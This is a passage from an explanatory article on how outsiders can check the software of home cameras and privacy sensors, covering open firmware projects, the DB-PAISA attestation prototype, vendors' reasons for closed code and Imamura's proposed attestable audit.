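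Small open-source projects come closer to letting outsiders check a device's software. Secluso publishes its source code and instructions for rebuilding it, but its README does not describe remote attestation. Its installation tool also adds unique credentials to each camera's copy of the software, so a checker has to compare the file before that step. ROOT Observer, another home camera, has open firmware. In the Raspberry Pi magazine article *ROOT Observer*, its maker said that the claims of privacy-focused camera companies are hard to verify when their software is closed. John Kaczman, a Secluso developer, mentioned OpenIPC and Thingino, which replace the firmware on some cheap cameras with open-source versions. A town with 500 installed cameras is unlikely to replace their firmware, since it would probably lose the manufacturer's support.

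*DB-PAISA* (Bagayatkar, Kim and Tsudik, 2024) describes a prototype sensor designed for passers-by instead of owners. The sensor answers a Bluetooth request from any nearby phone running the project's app. The signed answer links to the maker's list of the device's sensors and reports whether the software passed its latest check. The prototype used an ordinary chip without modified hardware, took 233 milliseconds to produce an answer, and checked its software every 300 seconds.

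With such a system, a pupil could query a device on a toilet ceiling to find out whether it had a microphone. The answer would be true only if the maker's list was accurate, and a hidden device would not reply. The software check would also miss a change made and reversed within the same five minutes. Still, the pupil would get a specific, signed statement without having to ask the school, which is more than the Halo's buyers could get from some of its sales pages.

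### Why makers keep their software closed

Bagayatkar and colleagues say that device makers often blame weak security features on limits of size, energy and money, and that they have little incentive to add better ones. *MADEA* (2025) describes the secure hardware for attestation as too costly for most connected devices. The cost argument is reasonable for a cheap smart plug but weak for a sensor as expensive as the Halo 3C.

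Security is another reason to keep code closed, since attackers can study published code for flaws. However, hackers found flaws in the Halo even though its code was closed. Apple chose instead to pay outsiders to look for flaws. A small company that can't fix flaws quickly has a stronger case for secrecy, although customers might reasonably hesitate to buy a networked microphone from it.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold code. A gunshot detector or a video search tool may be most of what a company has to sell, and it may include licensed code that the company has no right to publish. Imamura proposes an "attestable audit" for such cases. The maker runs an agreed checking program on its secret source code inside a protected area of a chip, and the chip signs the result together with a fingerprint of the code. An attestable build then links that code to the software on the device.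 A buyer could learn that the code passed the check without seeing the code.

Imamura acknowledges that a maker could exploit the method by running many audits and publishing only the favourable ones. The buyer should therefore specify the check in advance, for example a search for any face-embedding model. Imamura's prototype scanned Python programs for security flaws, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a camera.
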